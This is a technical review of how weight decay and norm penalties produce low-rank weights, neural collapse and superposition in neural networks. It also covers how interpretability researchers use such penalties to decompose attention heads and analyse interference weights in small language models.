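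To tell the two explanations apart, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the pattern of co-occurrence. This test works for their artificial tasks, but days and months in real text are both correlated and useful for calculation. Engels and colleagues concluded from interventions that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B calculate with circular representations of them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses a different method. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 in base 10 and then converts 14 to February, although it also represents the months in a circle.

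Weekdays in the same model seem closer to separate presence-coding features than to positions on a continuous circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that activations from ordinary text clustered at seven places on the circle, with none in between. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are at least 44° apart. This is consistent with the model having inherited the arrangement from word statistics. But these studies examined models after training and didn't vary the weight decay, so they can't show whether saving weight contributed to the arrangement.

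## Classifiers with activation functions between the matrices

The nuclear-norm identity requires two neighbouring matrices with nothing between them. In most classifiers, and in the MLPs of a transformer, a ReLU separates the matrices, so their product no longer determines what the network computes. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The input weights are (1, −1) and the output weights are (1, 1). Their product is 1 − 1 = 0, so a linear network with the same weights would output zero for every input, and the nuclear norm of the product is also zero. But the L2 penalty is 2λ, the minimum for any weights that compute |x|.

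A weaker rule still holds for each hidden unit. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, a network can multiply a unit's input weights by c and divide its output weights by c without changing the output. It cannot rotate the hidden units into one another, as a linear network can. The lowest penalty comes from giving each unit input weights bᵢ and output weights aᵢ of equal norm, and the total is

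λ Σ ‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖, summed over the hidden units.

This penalty has the same form as the one on pairs of dimensions under rotary encoding, and the same kind of threshold. A unit with tiny weights grows only if it can reduce the loss at a rate above λ. Weight decay therefore limits how many hidden units a network uses, but the formula does not favour units with similar weights, so proving that the matrices have low rank requires a different argument.

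### Low rank from the gradients

One training example changes a weight matrix by a matrix of rank 1. If h is the input vector to a layer with weights W, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to Wh, the gradient with respect to W is δhᵀ. W can have high rank only if many examples change it in different directions, or if it still contains its random starting weights.

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, turned this into a bound for SGD with B examples per step. Their penalty is λ‖W‖², without the half, so each step multiplies W by 1 − 2μλ, where μ is the learning rate, and adds a matrix of rank at most B. After n steps, W consists of a matrix of rank at most nB plus the old W, shrunk by a factor of (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ. Once the old part is small enough to ignore, W is within a fraction ε of its own norm of a matrix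 with rank at most

B log(2/ε) / (2μλ).

In a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights to many patches of an image, the bound is multiplied by the number of patches. The proof assumes that late in training the norm of W hardly changes from one step to the next. It makes no assumptions about the data and does not require training to reach a minimum.

The bound is usually too high to be informative, and Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that it need not be small. They compared it with the measured rank in a network with layers 10,000 units wide, trained with B = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. For ε = 0.1, the bound is about 11,200, more than the width. In a transformer, every token counts as a patch. At the settings of the 125-million-parameter language models from 2024, with about 97,000 tokens per step, the bound would be about three billion for matrices 768 wide, even if AdamW behaved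 like SGD.

The formula correctly predicts the direction of several effects. Galanti and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The average rank of its matrices fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. But they cut the learning rate tenfold three times during training, which made the bound a thousand times higher by the end, so the bound can't explain how low the final ranks were. Networks with lower rank were only slightly more accurate on new images.

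Rank can also be low because the examples form a few tight clusters. At a stationary point, λW equals the average of −δhᵀ over the examples. If all the examples of a class have the same label and the same activations at some layer, then at each later layer they all contribute the same rank-1 matrix to this average. In a classifier with ten classes, the weight matrices of all later layers then have rank at most 10, however wide the layers are.

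*Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues, 2024) extended this to classes that have only partly collapsed. Let V be the average squared distance of the examples from the centres of the best K clusters, measured over both activations and labels. The distance from W to the nearest matrix of rank K or less is at most MV/λ, where M measures how sharply the gradients curve as the activations change. The bound depends on squared distances because deviations from a cluster's centre average to zero, so their first-order effects cancel.

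The result requires a stationary point and smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. Because of the division by λ, the variation within clusters must be a thousand times smaller than the acceptable error at λ = 0.001, and smaller still if M is large. For a language model, one cluster per possible next token would not restrict the rank, because there are more tokens than dimensions.

The bound shows that clustering leads to low rank, but it doesn't show that weight decay causes clustering. Zangrando and colleagues proved that, under some constraints on the architecture, the weights are smallest when the classes are fully collapsed. They also found that from almost every starting point that fits the data, some path of decreasing loss leads to such a solution, though gradient descent need not follow it.

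### Equal norms and stable rank

In a linear network, balance gives neighbouring matrices the same singular values and aligns their singular directions. Much less of this holds with ReLUs. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026) proved in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks* that at a stationary point of a ReLU network without biases, all the weight matrices have the same Frobenius norm. Doubling any one matrix doubles the output, so a small rescaling changes the loss by the same amount whichever matrix is rescaled. The change in the penalty must cancel this change at a stationary point, so every matrix must contribute equally to the penalty.

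The paper tests this on pretrained language models, which don't meet the theorem's conditions. In Phi-2 and GPT-J, the norms of the MLP matrices and of the combined query, key and value matrices were of similar size. The norm of the attention output matrix was quite different, and the paper has no explanation for this.

Their result on rank uses the ratio R of the Frobenius norm to the largest singular value. They call R the stable rank, but it is the square root of the stable rank in the grokking experiments above. The theorem covers yes-or-no classification with the logistic loss and inputs of length at most 1. For a ReLU network with D layers and training loss ℓ at a non-zero stationary point,

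average of 1/R over the layers ≥ √λ / ℓ^(1/4 + 1/(2D)).

The proof relies on the fact that the output can't exceed the product of the matrices' largest singular values. If every matrix spread its norm thinly over many singular values, the output would be too small for its effect on the loss to offset the penalty on such large weights.

This bound is also weak at typical settings. One of their networks had 100 inputs, hidden layers of 1,000 and 100 units, and a single output, with λ = 0.0001. The two larger matrices have rank at most 100, so 1/R is at least 0.1 for each. The output layer is a single row, so its 1/R is exactly 1. The average is therefore at least 0.4 whatever the weights are, and the theorem adds information only when the training loss is below about 0.00014.

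The experiments are more informative than the bound. In a network with two hidden layers of 10 units, the average of 1/R rose with λ, even when the network misclassified many of its training examples. The measurements on pretrained models are less convincing. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori found that R was far below the matrices' dimensions, but a full-rank random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has an R of only about 32.

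### Six classes in four dimensions

Classifiers that keep training long after they fit their data often approach a state called neural collapse. All examples of a class end up with the same activations in the last hidden layer, and these shared vectors are as far apart in direction as possible. With K classes, this takes K dimensions, or K − 1 if the vectors average to zero. Many theorists had found this arrangement optimal in simplified models.

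Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, proved that neural collapse stops being optimal in deeper models with more classes. They studied the last L weight matrices of a classifier, with ReLUs between them. They assumed that the earlier layers are flexible enough to produce any vectors, so they treated the vectors that enter these last layers as free parameters with their own L2 penalty. For L = 3 with at least ten classes, or L ≥ 4 with at least six, they constructed a solution with a lower penalised loss than neural collapse.

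The construction is simplest with six classes. The network has four hidden dimensions, which form exactly six pairs, and each class gets a different pair. The class vectors are then (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and so on. They have no negative entries, so they can pass through several ReLU layers unchanged.

The matrix before the last ReLU has a detector for each class, with weights of 1/2 on the class's own two dimensions and −1/2 on the other two. The detector for (1, 1, 0, 0) outputs 1 for its own class, 0 for the four classes that share one dimension with it, and −1 for (0, 0, 1, 1). The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so each detector is active for only one class. The last matrix therefore receives six perpendicular vectors, as it would under neural collapse.

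At the detectors, just before the ReLU, the six classes form three pairs of opposite vectors, as sparse features do in the toy model of superposition. In the toy model, such a pair causes errors when both features are active. Each training image belongs to only one class, so that never happens here.

Since both arrangements give the last matrix the same input, they fit the data equally well and have the same penalty on that matrix. The table compares the L2 penalty on everything before the last ReLU, in multiples of λ, with one example per class and all penalties at equal strength.

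| Weight matrices L | One direction per class | Packed in pairs | Packed, with no ReLU before the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 9.68 | 7.14 |
| 4 | 12 | 11.45 | 8.49 |
| 8 | 24 | 19.14 | 14.27 |

The last column is the Schatten penalty from deep linear networks, (L/2) Σ σ^(2/L), for three singular values of 2 instead of six singular values of 1. ReLUs in the earlier layers reduce the saving because they force the class vectors to be non-negative. The vectors then share a common component, which occupies the fourth dimension and requires some extra weight. With L = 3, this outweighs the benefit of packing. This agrees with experiments by Súkeník and colleagues, who found nothing better than neural collapse for six or fewer classes at that depth.

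The saving grows with the number of classes. Five dimensions form ten pairs, so ten classes can each have their own pair, and with L = 4 the penalty is at least 12% lower than with one direction per class. A thousand classes need only 46 dimensions. In this setting, weight decay favours superposition of the classes, but Súkeník and colleagues proved that the best solution still gives all examples of a class the same vector in the last hidden layer.

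Gradient descent finds packed solutions. In the simplified model with ten classes and L = 4, the intermediate layers had ranks between 5 and 8, and the loss was lower than under neural collapse. The researchers also trained full image classifiers with five fully connected layers at the end and ordinary weight decay on every weight. The third of these layers had rank 5 to 7 for handwritten digits and 8 or 9 for CIFAR-10. These runs used strong decay (0.04 and 0.08), and on CIFAR-10 the rank fell below 10 only when decay was high.

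### Why training often finds the symmetric solution

With weak decay or wide layers, training often ends in neural collapse even when packing would give a lower loss. Garrod and Keating (2024) studied why in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, using a model with linear layers and cross-entropy loss.

Their packed solution groups four classes into two pairs. Each example scores 1 for its own class, −1 for that class's partner and 0 for the other two, so the matrix of scores has singular values 2 and 2. Under neural collapse, each example scores 3/4 for its own class and −1/4 for the others, which gives singular values 1, 1 and 1. The correct class leads each other class by 1 under neural collapse and by 1 or 2 with the pairs, so the pairs fit the data at least as well. The three weight matrices and the free input vectors make four factors, so weight decay in effect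 penalises the sum of the square roots of the singular values, which is 2.83 for the pairs and 3 for neural collapse.

In very deep models, two dimensions are enough for any number of classes. If the class vectors are evenly spaced on a circle, each has a larger dot product with itself than with any other. With ten classes, the dot product with itself is only 0.19 larger than with its nearest neighbour, so the scores have to be scaled up, but in a deep network this adds less to the penalty than extra dimensions would. Garrod and Keating proved that as L grows, all but at most two singular values of the best solution become negligible if λ falls faster than 1/L. If λ falls more slowly, every singular value goes to zero.

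Neural collapse persists partly because gradient descent can get stuck at this symmetric solution. When weight decay is weak, the loss does not curve downwards in any direction around that solution. Weight decay also creates suboptimal stationary points in deep linear networks.

Width may also matter. Each singular direction of the output passes through every hidden layer, where it can point in any direction, so a solution with more singular directions can be built from the weights in more ways. In very wide layers, the set of weights that give neural collapse has (K − 1)/r times as many dimensions as the set for a packed solution of rank r, which is 1.8 times for ten classes and rank 5. In Garrod and Keating's experiments, the share of runs that ended in neural collapse rose with width and tended to fall with stronger decay.

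However, the number of ways to build a solution does not by itself give the probability of reaching it, and they describe this part of the explanation as heuristic. It leaves out the starting weights, which strongly affect the final rank in linear networks. Still, their results mean that finding one direction per class in a trained network is poor evidence that the penalty favours that arrangement.

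### Residual connections

Modern classifiers and transformers have residual connections, which add each block's output to its input. According to *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025), these connections remove the conflict between weight decay and neural collapse in very deep networks, at least when each block contains one matrix.

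Their explanation uses a network that must multiply a single number by eᵃ. If each of its L residual blocks multiplies by 1 + a/L, the product is close to eᵃ, and the squared weights sum to a²/L. For a = 2, that sum is 0.4 with ten blocks and 0.04 with a hundred, so the penalty on the blocks almost disappears in a very deep network. Only the last matrix, which has no residual connection, still has a substantial penalty, and the symmetric arrangement is best for that matrix alone.

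With two matrices per block, the saving disappears. Each block multiplies by 1 + x², where x is the weight in both of its matrices, so x has to be √(a/L) and the squared weights sum to 2a at any depth. As with the number 6 stored as a product, the penalty on a product of two factors is proportional to its size, so dividing a among more blocks doesn't reduce the total. For such networks, Súkeník and colleagues proved that neural collapse is optimal in the limit if the decay on the blocks falls faster than 1/log L as the network gets deeper, while the decay on the last matrix stays fixed.

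Standard transformers have two matrices in each MLP and usually a fixed weight decay. It is not yet known what is optimal for them, but Súkeník and colleagues constructed a dataset for which neural collapse is not the limit. Their theorem on collapse also assumes that identical contexts always have the same label. That is reasonable for classifying reviews but not for pretraining a language model, where many different words can follow the same text.

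In the transformer proof, if the total penalty on the blocks goes to zero, the query and key matrices must also shrink to zero, so every head attends equally to all earlier tokens. The unpenalised embeddings and the first attention layer encode the relevant information about the text before each token. A trained transformer of ordinary depth is far from this limit.

The researchers trained residual networks and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks on images and film reviews. Measures of neural collapse generally improved with depth. For the networks with two matrices per block, they divided the weight decay by the number of blocks, so those runs also leave the open question unresolved.

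### Adding the weights of two networks

A network that uses only part of its weight space may have room for a second task. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori trained two networks on different tasks, added their weights entry by entry, and found that the combined network could perform both. This requires the inputs of the two tasks to be nearly orthogonal.

The reason is clearest in a network with one trained matrix W, followed by a ReLU and fixed output weights. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the rows of W, so after t steps the rows consist of training inputs plus a remnant of the starting weights W₀. Let x′ be an input of length 1 from the other task whose dot product with every training input is at most ε in size. Then

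‖Wx′‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)ᵗ ‖W₀x′‖ + ε(1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ)/λ.

If both terms are small, W hardly responds to the other task's inputs, and adding it to the other network does little harm. Weight decay is needed to make the first term small, because without it the random starting weights would remain and disturb the other task. In the main experiment, with η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and 100,000 steps, decay shrank the contribution of the starting weights to about 0.005% of its original size.

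The second term is a problem unless the inputs are almost exactly orthogonal. With λ = 0.0001, even ε = 0.01 allows an error of about 100, while the labels are 1 and −1. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori argue that near-orthogonality is realistic because high-dimensional spaces can contain very many nearly orthogonal vectors. But two random unit vectors in 512 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in size, which would allow an error of over 400.

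In the experiments on artificial data, the two tasks used exactly orthogonal inputs. The networks had two hidden layers with ReLUs, and after long training the sum of the two networks had a low loss on both tasks. The sum did badly when the networks learned conflicting labels for overlapping inputs. It also did worse when weight decay was too weak. The researchers report similar results on pictures of clothing, including pictures the networks had not seen in training.

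The proof for one trained matrix doesn't require low rank, although the paper attributes the success of merging to it. If each task's inputs span 50 of 100 dimensions, both matrices can have rank 50 and their sum still works, because each matrix maps the other task's inputs to zero. Low rank and successful merging occurred together in the experiments, but weight decay causes both, so this is weak evidence that low rank makes merging succeed.

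Orthogonality is harder to achieve in deeper ReLU networks, because hidden activations after a ReLU are never negative, and two such vectors are orthogonal only if no unit is active in both. The tasks would have to use separate hidden units to avoid interfering at all. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori's 2025 preprint included a theorem for deep ReLU networks with exactly orthogonal inputs, under further assumptions about which units stay active, but the main text of the published paper omits it. The published theorems cover the network with one trained matrix and deep linear networks that are balanced at initialization.

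Merging of this kind is close to the opposite of superposition, since it works when the tasks occupy separate directions.

### Several kinds of arithmetic in one network

Training one network on several tasks from the start allows more sharing. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) describes small transformers that learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time, using two shared transformer layers and separate output layers. Some runs added a third task, x² + y². Every setting with nonzero weight decay led to grokking.

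The table shows when the networks trained on two tasks reached 90% accuracy on unseen additions, averaged over three runs. They took almost exactly as long to reach that accuracy on multiplication.

| Weight decay λ | Steps | Learning rate × λ × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9.8 |
| 0 | never | – |

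The right-hand column measures how much decay alone would have shrunk a weight by the time the network generalised, so a value of 9 means a factor of e⁹, or about 8,000. Between λ = 0.1 and 0.5, the networks generalised after nearly the same amount of shrinkage. This fits the explanation that grokking happens once weight decay has removed what the data don't support. The paper describes two regimes that meet near λ = 0.3, but a single rule, with waiting time proportional to 1/λ, fits the times in this range about as well.

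Stronger decay reduced the number of directions needed to describe the final solution. These are directions of the training path, so their number does not measure the rank of the weight matrices or the number of features. The analysis took up to 100 snapshots of all the weights, subtracted the starting weights, and computed the main directions in which the snapshots varied. Four to eight of these were enough to describe the final solution. Each direction is a list of about 300,000 numbers, one for every weight, and a single direction can change every weight matrix at full rank.

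The weight matrices remained at full rank. Removing the smaller singular values of each layer destroyed the networks' performance, and so did scaling all the weights up or down by 5%. In the query and key matrices, one singular value came to dominate as the networks generalised, but the others were evidently necessary.

The networks with three tasks also complicate this interpretation, because by one measure their training paths were simpler without decay. The strongest direction accounted for 70 to 80% of the path in the runs without decay, where the networks only memorised, but only 50 to 55% with a decay of 1.0.

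The paper also reports that the output layers for different tasks were nearly orthogonal and interprets this as a geometric separation between tasks. With three tasks, the cosines between the layers stayed within about 0.01 of zero. Each output layer has more than 12,000 weights, and the cosine between two random vectors with that many entries typically has a magnitude of about 0.009, so the layers were no more separate than random vectors would be. Testing whether the tasks share features would require measuring directions in the activations.

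## Using the penalty to take attention heads apart

A single attention head in a trained model often does several unrelated jobs. For example, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also help to complete acronyms. Researchers would like to replace such a head with many simpler ones that do one job each. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt at the AI company Anthropic to do this with a penalty built from nuclear norms.

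They trained an attention replacement layer, which has many more heads than the original layer and learns to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The original model stays fixed. Besides the squared error, the training loss includes a penalty for each head,

(‖W_QK‖∗ × ‖W_OV‖∗)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1,

where W_QK and W_OV are the head's QK and OV products.

Computing nuclear norms at every training step is expensive. By the two-factor identity, half the sum of squared weights can stand in for each norm:

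[½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) × ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²)]^β.

The whole expression rises with each of the two sums, so its lowest value for given QK and OV products is the original penalty.

In effect, the penalty gives each head its own strength of weight decay. If q and o are the two sums and λ is the penalty's overall strength, the query and key weights decay with strength λβq^(β−1)o^β. The more a head copies, the more strongly the penalty shrinks the weights that determine where it attends.

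### Why β lies between one half and one

Suppose the current token is "match" and "tennis" occurred earlier. A head can attend from "match" to "tennis" and raise the probability that the next token is "point". A rule that uses an earlier token and the current token to predict the next one is called a skip-trigram. Another, independent skip-trigram might use "violin" and "string" to predict "quartet".

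One head can store both rules. Its QK product then has one singular direction that links "match" to "tennis" and another that links "string" to "violin", and its OV product has one direction for each prediction. If one head stores k independent rules, all of strength 1 and in perpendicular directions, its QK and OV products each have nuclear norm k. The penalty is (k × k)^β = k^(2β) for this shared head and k for k separate heads, so separate heads have the lower penalty when β is above 1/2.

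The rules need not be equally strong. If rule i has strength aᵢ in the QK product and bᵢ in the OV product, then for β of 1/2 or more

Σ(aᵢbᵢ)^β ≤ (Σ√(aᵢbᵢ))^(2β) ≤ (Σaᵢ × Σbᵢ)^β.

The left side is the penalty for separate heads, and the right side is the penalty for a shared head. The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again.

An induction head, by contrast, should be kept whole. It looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next, so after one "Harry Potter" in a text, the next "Harry" makes "Potter" more likely. Suppose it compares tokens along N directions and copies along M directions. Any match can lead to any copied content, so replacing the head with rank-one heads requires one for each combination, which gives NM heads with a total penalty of NM. The penalty for the whole head is (NM)^β, which is lower when β is below 1.

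The table gives the penalties for β = 3/4, next to those of ordinary weight decay in multiples of λ. It does not account for any competition for attention within a head.

| Computation | Product penalty, one head | Product penalty, separate heads | Weight decay, one head | Weight decay, separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 independent skip-trigrams | 64 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Induction with N = M = 16 | 64 | 256 | 32 | 512 |
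| 16 skip-trigrams with the same earlier token | 8 | 16 | 8 | 32 |

Splitting the induction head only along its matching directions would give 16 heads and a product penalty of 128, still twice that of the whole head.

The exponent β also determines how the penalty treats cases between these two. A head with 16 matching and 16 copying directions has 256 possible combinations. At β = 3/4, keeping the head whole gives a lower penalty than separating it fully if the computation uses more than 64 of these combinations. The threshold is about 28 at β = 0.6 and about 147 at β = 0.9.

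### Low rank does not give one feature per head

Ordinary weight decay adds the two nuclear norms instead of multiplying them. For k independent skip-trigrams, the sum is 2k however they are grouped into heads, so weight decay does not favour putting them in separate heads, although it does keep the induction head from being split across heads.

A head's rank is therefore weak evidence of how many functions it performs. Han and colleagues found OV products that used nearly all of their dimensions, and a head with such a product could be doing one broad copying operation or applying dozens of separate rules.

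A rank-one head can still implement several rules, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose "tennis" supports two rules, one that completes "match" with "point" and one that completes "Grand" with "Slam". A head can store both by attending to "tennis" from either word and raising the probability of both completions. Its two products each have rank 1, but it also makes "match Slam" and "Grand point" more likely. Both penalties favour this merged head. Only the error term can favour separating the rules, and it does so only if the original layer doesn't also make the wrong completions more likely.

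A similar problem arose with a different method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which splits each weight matrix of a small language model into rank-one pieces. The pieces were trained so that on any given input the model needs only a few of them, and switching off any combination of the others does little harm. Some pieces still seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the piece's direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. The researchers therefore added a penalty on how often the model needs each piece. The penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency, so two rarely used pieces add less to the total penalty than one piece that does the work of both.

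### What the replacement layer learned

Jermyn and colleagues found some heads in the replacement layer that implemented specific skip-trigrams and others that appeared to perform induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, and the team eventually moved on to simpler experiments. They think this was most likely because they had not optimised the training well. Large numbers of heads were hard to train efficiently, the loss had many adjustable settings, and they had no single measure for comparing versions. They still think the approach could probably work, though not easily.

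The penalty may have made training harder in a way they don't mention. If a head's OV product is fixed and its query and key weights have a small size ε, its QK product has size ε², so attending selectively can lower the error only in proportion to ε². The penalty grows as ε^(2β), which is ε^1.5 at β = 3/4 and much larger than ε² when ε is small. A head that has lost its QK weights therefore cannot easily regain them, just as a deep linear network cannot easily regain a lost direction. This happens for every β below 1, and β has to be below 1 to keep induction heads whole.

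The product also lets a head copy any amount without penalty if its QK weights are all zero, in which case it attends equally to all earlier tokens.

He and colleagues got a replacement layer to train by limiting the heads directly. In their version, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), every OV product has rank 1, and only the most active heads contribute to the output at each token. For Pythia-160M, a small open language model, they replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which 64 are active at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the 32 heads per layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active at a time. The replacement layers for Pythia included heads for induction, counting upwards and abbreviations in brackets.

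The QK side remained much more complex. When He and colleagues made the QK dimension smaller than in the original heads, the error rose sharply, even with the same total number of parameters. They kept the original dimension of 64 or 128 and let groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share their query and key weights. Each group resembles an ordinary attention head with a sparsity limit on its OV dimensions, so the method is better at separating what heads copy than where they attend.

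Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to rebuild attention patterns from rank-one QK features. About a thousand induction features produced nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more barely reduced the error. Perhaps deciding where to attend usually takes several dimensions, even for a single task. If so, the skip-trigram with rank 1 in both products is still a useful test for a penalty, but it doesn't represent most attention well.

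Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now uses Lorsa to let users trace how Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model, produces a prediction. It replaces the model's attention layers with Lorsa heads and its MLPs with sparse features.

### Features that spread across heads

Taking heads apart one at a time works only if each job belongs to one head. In attention superposition, a layer instead stores more attention features than it has heads by spreading them across several heads. A toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had to imitate five artificial attention heads with two. The two heads learned mixtures of the five, in an arrangement much like those in the toy model of superposition. The effect appeared when the five heads' OV weights were sparse and mostly disappeared when they were dense.

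To look for the same thing in a language model, Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders on an 18-layer transformer. A multitoken transcoder predicts a layer's output from 100,000 features, few of which are active at once. Each feature detects something at one token and moves it to others, using its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. A version restricted to one head per feature usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and those features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

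A free mixture has more parameters than a single choice of head, so it would probably fit a little better even if most features belonged to one head. The extra parameters don't as easily explain a factor of two to four or the loss of interpretability. Jermyn and colleagues treat the result as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

Other methods also suggest that attention computations can be spread across heads. For each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M, He and colleagues counted the original heads needed to account for 90% of its output. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one, a quarter needed two, and the remaining quarter needed three or more. In a four-layer model with six heads per layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found no query or key piece confined to a single head. They point out that non-zero weights in several heads are only weak evidence of a shared computation. Their ablation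 provides stronger evidence, because removing one query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "superposition" for layers that perform more computations than the number of heads they spread them across. A layer could also spread a single large job across six heads, which would not be superposition in this sense.

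Weight decay does not explain the spreading. A skip-trigram in one head has a penalty of 2λ, with λ for attending and λ for copying. If two heads attend just as sharply and each copies at half strength, the penalty rises to 3λ. Spreading may help by adding capacity. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the heads that attend to recent tokens seem to read from mostly different directions. Each head can copy along at most 128 of the model's 768 dimensions, so several heads together can carry more information about a recent token than one can.

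Jermyn and colleagues also checked whether attention features come in distinct sizes. They thought there might be many features that copy along one dimension, as in a skip-trigram, and a few that copy along many, as in induction. Since a multitoken transcoder gives every feature a single OV dimension, copying along many dimensions should appear as a large group of features with the same mixture of heads. The group sizes instead followed a smooth power law, with no gap between small and large.

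This is indirect evidence about rank, because such a model can divide one dimension's worth of content among several features. But if OV dimension does vary continuously, that is a reason to use a penalty that lets OV rank vary between heads, rather than setting it to 1 for every head as Lorsa does.

The spreading may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which describe activations with a small number of active features, on the value vectors from two layers with clear induction heads. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same error. A replacement for a single layer would miss any feature that two layers share.

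### Large weights between unrelated features

To read a computation from the model's weights, researchers who had found the right features would still need to know how strongly each feature affects every other. Each of these connections is an entry in a product of matrices with a small inner dimension, not a separately stored weight, so changing one also changes others.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the consequences in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They multiplied out the matrices to get a separate weight for every connection between tokens, positions, MLP features and predicted tokens, about 331 million weights in all.

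The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to the prediction "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Olah and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for such connections, which either do nothing useful or make the predictions worse. They are a by-product of compression. If 4,096 unit vectors point in random directions in 256 dimensions, the dot product of two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.06, but the largest dot product between one vector and the others is typically about 0.22. A useful connection weaker than that would be hard to distinguish from a meaningless one by its size.

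The weight to "utions" does little harm because other parts of the network strongly suppress that prediction. Turner and colleagues therefore scored each weight by how much it changes the output probabilities on real text. By this measure, the weight to "utions" has about a thousandth of the effect of the strongest weights from "IN". When they removed the 70% of weights with the least effect, the loss on new text rose by only about 0.01 nats, which raises perplexity by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats.

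A weight's size was a much worse guide to what could be removed, although it isn't useless. For example, in a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were for pieces of Chinese characters, which makes sense.

The pruned model was still complicated, since the remaining 30% is about 99 million weights, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of all the weights, nearly half helped the predictions on average, though many of these effects were tiny. Turner and colleagues suspect that better features would allow a sparser description, but that a better score for the weights would not help much. Removing weights in this way also doesn't compress the model itself, because each weight is an entry of a product and has no parameter of its own to delete.

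The experiment used a model trained without weight decay, so it does not test whether decay makes interference weights more or less common. The geometry suggests that lower rank would make them worse if the number of features stayed the same, because halving the width roughly doubles the minimum overlap, as in the toy model of superposition. A penalty on rank can therefore simplify each matrix but make the connections between features harder to read, unless it also removes enough features.
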